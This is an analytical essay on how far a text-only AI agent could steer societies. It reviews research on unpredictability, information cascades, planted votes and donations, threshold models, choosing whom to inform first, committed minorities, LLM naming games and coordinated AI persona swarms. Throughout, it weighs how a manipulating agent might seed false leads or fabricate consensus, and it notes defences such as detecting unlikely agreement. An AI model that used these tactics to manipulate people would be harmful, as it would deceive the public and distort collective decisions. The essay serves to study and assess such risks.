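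People also respond to attempts at control. If shoppers expect the government to cut sales tax next month to boost sales, they put off buying a car, and sales fall before the cut begins. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past data are an unreliable guide to a new policy because people adapt their behaviour to the policy in force.

Alexeeva and colleagues point out that a central bank can control inflation more easily if people believe its announcements. A firm that expects prices to rise by 2 percent tends to raise its own by about that much, so the bank has less to do. This influence depends on the bank's reputation, which an unknown author of messages does not have.

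The rules of an economy also change. After the crash of 1987, American exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, so a model fitted to earlier data would have described a market that no longer existed. The economist Paul Samuelson, whom Akhmet and colleagues quote, observed that the conservation laws of physics have no counterpart in economics. A controller that learns from past records, as the OGY controller does, may therefore have to start learning again just when people begin to notice its effects.

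### How much of success and of life can be predicted

Researchers can measure the accuracy of predictions about a society whether or not it is chaotic. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often Twitter users would retweet a link, using only information available before someone posted it. Their data included 852 million posts by 51 million users from February 2015. They scored each model by the share of the variation in retweet numbers it explained, where 0 is no better than guessing the average every time and 1 is always right.

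| Information given to the model | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Content of the link, including its past success | well below 0.05 |
| Basic facts about the user, such as number of followers | nearly 0.2 |
| The same, with the user's past success added | 0.42 |
| The same, for posts with complete information | 0.48 |

The best model left more than half of the variation unexplained. Its typical error was only about 28 percent smaller than that of always guessing the average. Predictions based on the user's past success alone were nearly as accurate as those based on all the inputs together.

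Who posted the link mattered far more than what it was about. But the models used only crude information about content, such as the website, the subject and the words of the title. They did not compare two ways of wording the same message, so the result provides little evidence about how much good wording can help to start a large cascade.

It is also hard to tell how much of the unexplained variation is due to chance. Martin and colleagues suspect that most of it is, because adding more information had stopped improving their predictions. To find out how well a perfect forecaster could do, they simulated cascades in an artificial network of seven million users. Predictions could be much more accurate if the forecaster knew everything about the network and how appealing each item was, and if all items were about equally appealing. Small errors in judging appeal, or modest differences in appeal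 between items, made even the best possible predictions much less accurate.

Predictions improve once a cascade is under way, because items that do well early tend to keep doing well. Martin and colleagues excluded such predictions because they do not show how to create a success in the first place. They are still useful for steering, because an author can post twenty messages and promote whichever one spreads without knowing beforehand which it will be. However, the author can choose only among the messages that happen to succeed, and these may not include one with the desired effect.

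Individual lives have proved even harder to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020), 160 teams received data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. They used the data to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes, which included eviction and a parent's loss of a job. They were only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables. This shows that a large file on a person may reveal little about what will happen to them six years later. The lives may still have been predictable in principle, since a survey misses a great deal and 4,000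 families are few for so many variables.

### AI forecasters

The Twitter and Fragile Families studies used older statistical and machine-learning methods, and AI has since become much better at forecasting. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and another AI system came second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026).

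Metaculus also directly compares professional forecasters with bots. Ben Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher than a team of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it was 20 points. Metaculus uses logarithmic scoring, so a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question means assigning the true answer about 1.2 times the probability that the other side did.

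The bots therefore trailed earlier because they lacked skill, not because they had reached the limit of what anyone can predict. It is unclear how much more they can improve, since they could tie with the best humans whether both were close to that limit or far from it.

Steering events also requires more than forecasting them. Forecasting contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, whereas a controller has to know what would happen if it sent one message rather than another. The vote count shows whether an election forecast was right, but nobody can rerun the election with a different message. If an agent can try different messages on many similar people, it can compare the results, but it can't do this with a single election or bank.

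### The argument from chaos in the brain

AI Impacts argues that chaos also limits how well a machine could manipulate an individual. The most powerful imaginable manipulator would simulate its victim's brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the one that worked best. If the brain is chaotic, even a nearly perfect copy would soon behave differently from the original. The manipulator would then have to rely on rules of thumb about how people tend to react, as human manipulators do. This would make people less "hackable" than some writers on AI fear.

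There is good evidence of chaos in parts of the nervous system. In one group of cells in a guinea pig's brain, uncertainty about the cells' state doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The human retina's response becomes chaotic when a light flashes more than about 15 times a second. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of the whole brain's normal electrical activity show chaos or noise, but recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic. Taro Toyoizumi and Yu Terada of RIKEN (2024) investigated the hypothesis that the constant background activity of the cortex is chaotic too.

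However, a chaotic brain can still respond to a message in a regular way. The smell-processing region of a rabbit's brain is normally chaotic, but when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, the activity settles into a regular pattern specific to that smell. The smell selects one of the unstable cycles within the chaos, much as an OGY controller does. In The Transmitter's *Is the brain uncontrollable like the weather*, the neuroscientist Kanaka Rajan also describes the brain's chaos as controllable.

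The argument works against manipulation that depends on knowing exactly what a person will do. Nobody can simulate a brain well enough to predict which word a person will say in ten minutes, and if AI Impacts is right about the chaos, nobody ever will. But most manipulation needs much less precision. A swindler wants the victim to transfer the money and doesn't care how the reply is worded. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour doesn't depend on the chaotic parts of the brain, and that chaotic activity may still have predictable statistics. It compares rules of thumb about people to weather records, which beat detailed simulations for forecasts more than about ten days ahead. Such rules can be useful, just as weather records let a hotel owner plan for a warm July without knowing whether it will rain on the fifth.

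In a conversation, the manipulator can also adjust to each reply, so it does not have to predict the whole exchange. AI Impacts suggested checking its argument against the most effective brainwashing humans have achieved, but had not done so. Until someone does, chaos in the brain is a reason to doubt that a person can be controlled perfectly, but it does not tell us how much control is possible.

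Chaos matters even less to an agent that writes to many people and cares only about the total. Suppose a message raises the chance that a reader will support a proposal from 50 to 52 percent. The agent can hardly tell whether the message worked on any one reader, but among a million readers it gains about 20,000 supporters, while chance alone would typically make two groups of that size differ by only about 700. Experiments on persuasion by AI measure average effects of this kind.

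The same contrast appears on Twitter. An earlier model that Martin and colleagues discuss explained only 0.34 of the variation in size between individual cascades. When its makers averaged over many cascades, the predicted and actual sizes agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98. But the calculation for the million readers assumes that they decide independently. If they can see and copy one another's choices, a few early decisions may sway the rest, and chance no longer averages out.

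## Information cascades: when people copy those before them

People who can see what others have chosen often copy them, and often with good reason. A traveller who finds one restaurant full and the one next door empty has learned something about the food. But if the diners also picked the place because it looked busy, the whole crowd may be relying on the judgment of the first two or three diners. Economists call such a run of copied choices an information cascade. Someone who wanted to steer a crowd might hope to do it with little effort by supplying those first few choices.

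### How sensible people form a herd

Two papers independently explained how this can happen among people who reason well and have no wish to conform. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines a hundred people choosing between restaurants A and B, when general opinion slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence that B is better, but the one with evidence for A chooses first. The second person sees this choice, decides that it cancels out her own evidence, and follows general opinion to A. She would have chosen A whatever her own evidence was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons the same way, as does everyone after, and all hundred end up at A.

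Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give a version in which the odds are easy to calculate. People decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that points the right way with probability p, and sees what everyone before them chose but not why. Suppose p is 70 percent.

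Ann chooses first and follows her signal. If Ben's signal agrees with Ann's choice, he does the same. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so he tosses a coin. If Ann and Ben make the same choice, Carol copies them even if her own signal points the other way, because the chance that they are right is still 57 percent. Dan knows that Carol would have copied whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her choice and copies too, as does everyone after him. If Ann and Ben choose differently, their choices cancel out, and Carol follows her own signal, as Ann did.

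Ann and Ben are both right 59.5 percent of the time and both wrong 19.5 percent of the time. In the remaining 21 percent they disagree and the process starts again. A wrong herd therefore forms with probability 19.5/(19.5 + 59.5), or about 25 percent. The general formula is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2 − 2p + 2p²)

Someone who relied only on their own signal would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so the herd is only slightly more accurate than one person. A thousand people who pooled their signals would almost never be wrong.

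Suppose somebody plants a wrong choice as Ann's, and the others believe it is real. Ben makes the same choice if his signal is wrong (30 percent) or if his signal is right but the coin lands the wrong way (35 percent), so a wrong herd starts immediately 65 percent of the time. In the other 35 percent of cases the process starts again, and a quarter of those also end in a wrong herd. The total chance of a wrong herd is about 74 percent, up from 25 percent. Planting two wrong choices at the start would make a wrong herd certain. Once a herd has formed, planting even a hundred choices would add nothing.

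In theory, one false choice can sway any number of people, and whoever plants it knows which way they will probably go. But the result depends heavily on how much people trust the first choice. If they think Ann is even slightly better informed than they are, Ben always defers to her, and a planted choice produces a wrong herd every time. Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone in Ann's position a fashion leader, and they advise anyone promoting a useful innovation to start by persuading the best-informed people in a community. If people think Ann is slightly less reliable than they are, perhaps because they suspect her choice was planted, Ben follows his own signal whenever it conflicts with her choice. The chance of a wrong herd then drops to about 38 percent.

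### Why herds break easily

In this model, a herd of a million people contains no more information than the first few choices, and everyone in it knows that. Carol was only 57 percent sure when she went against her own signal, and the millionth person with a contrary signal is no surer. A public report against the herd would make that person follow their own signal again if it is right slightly more than 57 percent of the time. The report can be much weaker evidence than one person's private signal, however large the herd is.

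Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when such reports arrive at random, assuming that signals and reports are each right 75 percent of the time. Without reports, the thousandth person is in a correct herd 81 percent of the time. This rises to 86 percent with an average of one report per thousand people, and to 98 percent with an average of ten.

They also describe a village in New Mexico where a new hybrid maize yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers planting it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent in 1949 because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

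Information cascades are easier to reverse than other kinds of conformity. If people punish those who deviate, or if a product is more useful when others have it too, each new follower gives the next one a stronger reason to join. In a pure information cascade, later followers add no new information, so contrary evidence only has to outweigh the few choices that started it. Someone who starts a cascade with a deliberately misleading choice can therefore benefit only until somebody publishes a credible correction.

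### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in 1997 with urns containing different mixtures of coloured balls. They chose an urn at random, privately showed each participant one ball from it, and had the participants announce in turn which urn they thought it was. They paid participants for correct guesses. A cascade formed in most of the rounds where the early guesses made one possible. Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* and also found substantial cascades when they rewarded people for agreeing with one another.

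These experiments used short sequences of guesses. Later experimenters ran the urn game with 20 or 40 people in a row, long enough to test whether wrong herds last, and most did not. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reanalysed the results. When about 90 percent of the earlier guesses were wrong, 77 percent of the next guesses were wrong. When 64 percent of the earlier guesses were wrong, 57 percent of the next guesses were wrong. The participants were copying, but less than the theory predicts. Each person who trusted their own ball over the earlier guesses gave the next person a reason to do the same, so wrong majorities shrank.

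This suggests that an inferior option can stay on top only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as the share of people who have chosen it so far. If 90 percent have chosen it and the next person has a 77 percent chance of choosing it, its lead is shrinking.

Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s fail the test by a wide margin. Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same obviously wrong answer. People went along with the actors 37 percent of the time, a high rate for such an easy question but far below 100 percent. When one other person gave the right answer, conformity fell to 9 percent.

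### The Music Lab

One might expect copying to matter more in music than in the urn experiment, because a song has no right answer. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab, a website the researchers built where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads and developed separately, so the experimenters could repeat the same history eight times, which is impossible with real hits.

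Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who saw no download counts. Compared with their popularity among those visitors, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The gap in popularity and the differences between worlds were both larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The researchers concluded that no amount of skill or information would let an expert predict such hits reliably.

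Van de Rijt looked at the same data over time and came to a less dramatic conclusion. He correlated each world's ranking with the quality ranking, separately for the first and second half of its downloads. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The table gives averages over the eight worlds. The last column shows the correlation if visitors had chosen independently. Even then it would be below 1, because a limited number of downloads would not reproduce the quality ranking perfectly.

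| | First half | Second half | Second half, if visitors had chosen independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in a grid, random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs in a list, most popular first | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

In the grid, the effect of early luck had almost vanished by the second half. Van de Rijt says the same of the list, but that seems too strong, since the gap there was still noticeable and in one world popularity had moved further from quality. The same song came first in the other seven worlds, but a different song beat it in that one.

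Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) offer an explanation for the recovery in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*. They split each visitor's behaviour into two steps, choosing which songs to listen to and choosing which of those to download. Popularity affected only the first step. After hearing a song, people judged it for themselves, so a false reputation could bring a song more listeners without making them like it.

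The outcome was also easier to predict once a world was running. Ormerod and Glass (2009), in *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market*, found a rule that identified the eventual winner early with considerable, though imperfect, success.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested how well false download counts can promote a chosen song. In a new experiment with 12,207 participants, they let download counts build up and then reversed the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped counts and positions with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. After that, they added only real downloads to the counts.

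For most songs the false success or failure partly became real, but the best songs recovered. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because they followed the list to worse ones. Van de Rijt found that the better song gained ground in every pair where the swap had favoured the worse one. In the second half of the downloads after the swap, the best song was already ahead of the worst in both worlds, by 75 downloads to 74 in one and by 99 to 58 in the other. The experiment ended before anyone could see how far the other songs would recover.

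### Random votes and donations

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested a much smaller push on a real news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave some of 101,281 comments a single random vote when they were posted and left the others alone. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32 percent more likely to vote it up, and the comment's final rating was 25 percent higher on average.

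False downvotes, by contrast, attracted both more downvotes and people who wanted to correct them, and the two reactions cancelled out. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab experimenters, suggested that the site's users might simply have been inclined to vote things up. Upvotes led to more upvotes under stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not under those about economics, IT or general news.

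A higher score could have come from a change in who voted rather than in what people thought. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), one of the experimenters explains that they followed the same users over time to separate the two. The false votes drew more people into voting, but not especially those who tended to vote positively. The share of upvotes also changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

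Users don't correct false downvotes on every site. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes an experiment by Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger, whose program picked a new Reddit post every two minutes for five months and randomly voted it up, voted it down or left it alone. Upvotes again raised posts' final scores, but downvotes lowered them, without the correction that Muchnik and his colleagues had seen. Anyone planning to use a false vote would need to know how that site's users react.

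Money produced the largest effect. In 2014 van de Rijt and colleagues gave donations to randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had not yet received any. Projects given four donations went on to collect about eight times as many as those given none. A single donation had roughly half the effect of four, though with so few projects that difference could have been chance. Much of the effect therefore came from the first donation, perhaps because it showed that somebody took the project seriously. But the projects with a head start were no more likely to reach their funding goal, and Kickstarter pays a project's owners only if it does.

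The same team gave positive ratings to good product reviews on the site Epinions. Reviews given four of these false ratings received 19 percent more genuine ratings than reviews given none, but no more than reviews given just one. Other researchers showed people petitions with various numbers of signatures. When a petition appeared to have over a million, 67 percent of people signed it, compared with 62 percent when it appeared to have fewer than a hundred.

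### Copying bots

A text-only agent could write many of the early comments and reviews that people look to for guidance. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) tested whether people discount a crowd when they know it is made up of machines. Each of 1,997 people played 11 rounds of a game against 20 simple scripted programs. In every round, a player chose one of two options and then saw how many of the others had chosen each. The less popular option always paid more, so copying the majority cost money. Over the game, the programs gradually moved from one option to the other.

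About 30 percent of the players moved with the majority, and telling them that the others were bots made almost no difference. The players who knew held different beliefs about how their opponents behaved, but they barely acted on them. The 30 percent probably overestimates herding, because the experimenters deliberately made the rule hard to see and some people who chose at random would have moved with the majority by luck. The comparison between informed and uninformed players doesn't have this problem. It suggests that labelling a crowd as artificial may not stop people from following it, at least in a game for small stakes.

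### How long a false lead lasts

Most of these experiments stopped while people's choices were still shifting, so Van de Rijt ran one with enough people to see where they settled. He asked 5,068 people seven questions with two possible answers each, about topics such as wallpaper, modern art, and which of two film stars would make a better president. When people couldn't see how others had answered, between 31 and 41 percent chose the less popular answer. He then started the counter with false votes, for example 120 to 9, so that this answer appeared to have about 93 percent of the vote, and added real votes to the count as they came in.

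The first hundred people chose the falsely popular answer about half the time, which was more than they would have on their own but not enough to maintain its lead. The next hundred chose it somewhat less often, and in all seven cases the other answer ended up in front. Over the whole experiment, the false lead raised the share choosing the weaker answer by a few percentage points at most, and only one of the seven differences was statistically significant.

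A rough calculation shows why recovery can still take a long time. Suppose an option that 15 percent of people would choose on their own starts with 95 of the first 100 votes, and each new person's chance of choosing it is halfway between 15 percent and its current share. The option will lose its majority after about 520 total votes. If people instead give the crowd nine times as much weight as their own taste, this will take about 390,000 votes. The lead shrinks in both cases, but few comments, reviews or songs receive that many votes. This may be why the effect of the false upvotes on the news site lasted. People stop voting on a comment thread after a while, and the score stays where it is even if more votes would have corrected it.

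A false lead can also become permanent if people never see the alternative. In another version of the experiment, van de Rijt showed each person only the answers that two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If the two answers matched, the program entered that answer automatically. The weaker answer now won in two of the seven cases, with 54 and 55 percent. People were no more inclined to copy than before, but many had no choice. He argues that when inferior products stay on top in real life, limited shelf space or one-sided media coverage is a more likely cause than an urge to follow the crowd.

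An early nudge can therefore decide which option wins when people like the options about equally, and it can give a weaker option a temporary lead. That lead may be enough for a manipulator if it only has to last until a sale closes or a vote takes place. To keep a clearly worse option ahead, the manipulator has to control what people see, but when an agent only posts comments, the site's operator has that control.

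Quality in these experiments, however, means only what people choose when nobody influences them, which need not be true or good. If most people would believe a false but appealing story on first hearing it, the crowd's self-correction will favour that story. An agent that can write something people like better doesn't need a false lead, because the crowd will move in its direction anyway.

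## Tipping points, networks and committed minorities

A worker who wants a strike may still turn up for work if only three colleagues would walk out with her. She has already made up her mind and is waiting for enough others to join to make it safe, whereas people in an information cascade copy others who may know something they don't. Sociologists describe people like this worker by their threshold, the number or share of others who must act before they do.

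### A crowd of one hundred

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until everyone is rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins and the riot ends there. The two crowds differ by one person, but a newspaper would describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

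If r is the share of the crowd now rioting and F(r) is the share whose thresholds are r or lower, then F(r) is the share that will be rioting at the next step. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above that value, nearly everyone does, even though the average threshold is still 25.

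An agent that could make one person very slightly bolder could start the riot in the second crowd only by choosing one of the two people with threshold 2. But thresholds are invisible, and people may not know their own until they have to decide whether to join.

Knowing the thresholds of a whole city would not be enough either. Granovetter supposes that they are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, as in the first crowd, and that 100 residents gather at random. In 37 percent of such crowds nobody has a threshold of 0, so nothing happens, and in another 14 percent exactly one person riots. The model also implies that everyone riots in fewer than 3 percent of them, so the first crowd's total riot was a rare outcome. Granovetter's team also simulated crowds in which people paid more attention to friends than to strangers. In those simulations, the first crowd usually produced a single rioter,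 and the second rarely produced more than five or ten.

Adding more people can partly make up for not knowing the crowd. If five extra people who will riot regardless join one of these random crowds, everyone ends up rioting about 53 percent of the time. With ten extra people, this rises to about 92 percent, but ten people in a crowd of a hundred are no longer a small push.

### Global cascades

Most people can see only the few people they know. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, placed people with thresholds in a network of random links, made one of them act, and counted how many followed. In his main example, people act once 18 percent of their contacts have acted. Someone with five or fewer contacts therefore acts after just one of them does, since one in five is 20 percent, while someone with six or more acts only after at least two do.

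At the start only one person has acted, so the behaviour can spread only through the easily tipped people who need a single example. A very large cascade is possible only if enough of them are linked to one another. Watts derives the condition

Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

Here pₖ is the share of people with k contacts, ρₖ is the chance that such a person is easily tipped, and z is the average number of contacts. Dividing the left side by z gives the average number of new links that each link opens for the behaviour to spread along. If this number is below 1, the spread dies out.

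With an average of half a contact per person, this number is 0.5, because people know too few others. It rises to 1.9 with three contacts and falls to 0.3 with eight, because most people then have so many contacts that one example doesn't move them. Large cascades are possible only when people have an average of between about one and six contacts.

Near the upper end of this range, cascades are very rare and very large. In one set of 1,000 trials there, the behaviour died out almost at once 999 times and spread through essentially the whole network once. Anyone who had seen only the failures would have called the network stable. The person who started the one success would not have stood out beforehand, because success depended on whether that person was linked to the right cluster, which in turn depended on the thresholds and contacts of people several steps away.

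This unpredictability differs from that of the pinball table. People in Watts's model never go back once they have acted, so the final result depends only on the network, the thresholds and the starting person. Someone who knew all of these exactly could work out which person to choose, but a slightly inaccurate map of the network may not be enough. *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (Chandrasekhar, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in common models of spreading, a small error about where something starts can greatly change the forecast of where it will go, even if the map is perfect. If the starting point is known but the map lacks a tiny share of the links, forecasts of the spread can be far too low.

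### Choosing where to start

Suppose a firm can give its product to ten people and wants as many others as possible to adopt it. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, studied how to choose the ten, a problem computer scientists call influence maximization. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the best group in general, and a network of 4,000 people has about 3 × 10²⁹ possible groups of ten.

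A simple greedy algorithm gets reasonably close to the best group of ten starting people. The planner simulates the spread many times from each possible starting person and picks the one who reaches the most people on average. The planner then adds whoever would increase the total most, and repeats this step until there are ten. The second choice is often not the second most popular person, because that person may have mostly the same friends as the first choice.

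According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, this method guarantees about 63 percent of the best possible spread. The guarantee depends on diminishing gains, meaning that a new starter adds less when there are already more of them. Suppose the best group has ten starters. Adding all ten would close the gap between the current spread and the best possible one, so at least one of them must close at least a tenth of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After ten choices, at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of the original gap remains. With more starters, this limit rises towards 37 percent.

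An added starter can bring in more people than the one before. If everyone in a group waits for two others to act, the first starter brings in nobody and the second brings in the whole group. The greedy algorithm then has no basis for choosing the first starter.

When one contact is enough to spread news, carefully choosing who hears it first helps little. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, studied a model in which each newly informed person gets one chance to tell each contact, with a fixed probability of success. They found that either a few extra starting people chosen at random spread the news further than the best possible choice, or even the best choice doesn't spread it far. Akbarpour and colleagues got a similar result in a 2018 draft, even when the planner choosing the best starting people knew in advance which conversations would succeed.

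Their simplest example is a network in which one central person knows everyone and the rest know only that person. Each attempt to pass on the news succeeds half the time. Telling the central person informs about half the network, while telling one person at random informs only about a quarter. But if five random people hear the news, the chance that at least one of them tells the central person is 31/32, so they inform about 97 percent as many people as telling the central person directly would. News easily reaches popular people by chance because so many others know them. In simulations based on real villages, starting with 11 random people worked nearly as well as starting with 10 central ones in India, and 6 worked nearly as well as 5 in China.

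This weakens the idea that a very intelligent agent could achieve far more than a careless one by finding the perfect person to tell. An agent can spread simple news widely without intelligence or a map of the network if it can reach a few more people. However, the comparison is about how many people hear the news, and an agent that needed the news to reach one particular official would still have to know something about who talks to whom.

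Choosing the first people to inform at random works badly when people need several examples before they act, as Akbarpour and colleagues acknowledge. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* reports a field experiment in 200 villages in Malawi. It found that telling central farmers about a new farming method was important for getting the method to spread, and attributes this to farmers who had to learn from more than one person before trying it. But earlier results from the same project, which Akbarpour and colleagues discuss, showed very little spread beyond the first farmers, however the researchers chose them.

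Starting with the most popular people can also fail to spread a behaviour widely. In *The Influence “Paradox”*, Hsiao and Christakis (2026) simulated networks of 100 people, averaging about seven contacts each, who adopted a behaviour once 15 percent of their contacts had. Starting with the ten best-connected people led everyone to adopt it when links were random, but only slightly more than half when a few people had most of the links, because the others had few links to one another and so could not reinforce one another's choices.

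Hsiao and Christakis looked for the same pattern in a trial in Honduras, where health workers had introduced vitamins and chlorine for purifying water through the most popular villagers. Fewer people took up chlorine in villages where links were more concentrated, but vitamin uptake showed no such pattern. This fits the theory if chlorine needed more social support than vitamins, but they inferred that need from chlorine's lower uptake. They had only nine such villages for each product, too few to rule out that other differences between the villages explained the result.

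### How rarely online content spreads far

All these methods assume that people will pass things on, but chains of sharing online are usually short. In 2012 Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein compared seven online settings, including messaging services, games and a microblogging site. The vast majority of cascades were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. Longer chains made up a tiny fraction of all adoptions. Even the largest cascades often consisted mostly of people who got the item directly from one of a few dominant individuals.

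Goel and Watts, with Ashton Anderson and Jake Hofman, later studied about a billion shares of news stories, videos, pictures and petitions on Twitter. They measured the average number of steps between two people in the same cascade, which is low when everybody copies one source and high when the item passes from person to person in a long chain. Some popular items spread through long chains, but the average was typically low and not noticeably higher in larger cascades. An item's popularity depended mostly on the size of its largest single audience.

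A text-only agent that wants a large effect is therefore better off persuading one person with a million followers than trying to spread a message from person to person. Persuading such a person is a much more ordinary kind of influence, and they can refuse. The data are from before many social media feeds began to fill up with algorithmically chosen posts from strangers. Those feeds can give an unknown author a large audience without any chain of friends.

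### Committed minorities

A persistent group can achieve what a single well-placed start can't. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the experimenters paired people at random, showed both the same picture of a face, and asked them to name it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added people working for them, who used the same new name in every round whatever happened.

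The new name failed in all five groups where these committed people made up less than 25 percent. On average, only 6 percent of the other members were using it at the end. In all five groups where committed people made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In one pair of groups, a single additional committed person made the difference.

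A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose people use whichever name they met more often in their last 12 rounds, and toss a coin if there was a tie. If 20 percent of the group is committed to the new name, only about 1 percent of the others will switch to it at first, by chance. That makes the new name slightly more common, but the share who switch levels off below 2 percent. If 25 percent is committed, about 3 percent switch at first, which leads more to switch, until nearly everyone has. The threshold is about 24 percent, and it rises only to about 25.5 percent if a tenth of the group never gives up the old name.

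This comes closer to steering than Granovetter's crowd or Watts's network. The committed minority chooses the direction beforehand and doesn't need to know anyone's threshold. Once everyone has switched, each person has a reason to keep using the new name, so it should last even if the minority leaves. But one name for a face is as good as another, and the experimenters paid people to agree. People give up a religion or a political loyalty much less easily. Centola and colleagues say that the 25 percent figure is not universal and would be higher if people were attached to the old convention.

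A quarter of a population is a minority, but it can also be a large number of people. It was about six people in these groups but would be 250,000 in a city of a million. Other estimates vary widely. The figure is 10 percent in some theoretical models, and studies of women in corporate leadership suggest 30 to 40 percent. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, cite observational work in which minorities as small as 0.3 percent seem to have changed language or social norms. In such cases it is hard to tell whether the minority caused the change or adopted it early.

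### Conventions among language models

Ashery and colleagues ran a similar naming game with groups of copies of one language model instead of people. They typically used 24 copies per group, paired them at random, and told them to score points by choosing the same letter as their partner. Each copy could see only its own last five rounds. The groups settled on a shared letter without central direction, usually within about 15 rounds.

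Groups of copies often favoured a particular letter even when individual copies, asked without any history, showed no preference. The bias came from how the models reacted to sequences of success and failure, so nobody could have found it by testing a single copy.

The researchers then added copies that always chose the other letter. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In groups of 48 using the model Llama 3, a single committed copy, or 2 percent, was enough, but it was moving the group from the letter it tended to avoid to the one it tended to favour. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured letter with no committed copies. Moving Llama 2 groups off their favoured letter took a two-thirds majority.

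A small minority could therefore steer these groups easily only in a direction they already leaned. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, and their results varied so much that they are a poor guide to how large a minority would be needed to steer current models. AI agents that work in teams are a natural target for a text-only agent because they influence one another largely through text.

### Coordinated AI personas

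One author can also appear to be many people. In Centola's experiment, everyone met the committed members in proportion to their numbers, but online some people write far more than others. If 1 percent of the accounts in a forum post 33 times as often as the rest, they write a quarter of the posts. It is unclear whether readers would respond as Centola's players did, since they might notice the same few names appearing. An AI system could avoid this by posting under many names, if somebody gave it the accounts.

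Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI personas could soon, by themselves, join communities, adapt to how their members behave and fabricate a consensus. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* contrasts them with older bots, which were easy to spot because they posted copies of the same text. It explains that the main danger of swarms is that an illusion of widespread agreement can shift opinions and norms.

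The article by Schroeder and colleagues makes a policy argument and does not measure how far such personas have moved anyone. It gets some support from the experiment in which people followed a majority of bots even after learning they were bots, though only for a game with small stakes. To defend against swarms, the researchers recommend looking for statistically unlikely agreement and reducing the rewards for fake engagement. Detection based on unlikely agreement is harder to evade as a swarm grows, because personas that write a quarter of a community's posts and all push the same way leave the site's operator a lot of evidence.

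## Small trades and how prices respond

A trader can move a price without changing anyone's mind, unlike someone who floods a forum with invented personas. Buying shares uses up the cheapest offers and leaves only more expensive ones. Even small trades move prices surprisingly far, and researchers have measured the effect with unusual precision.

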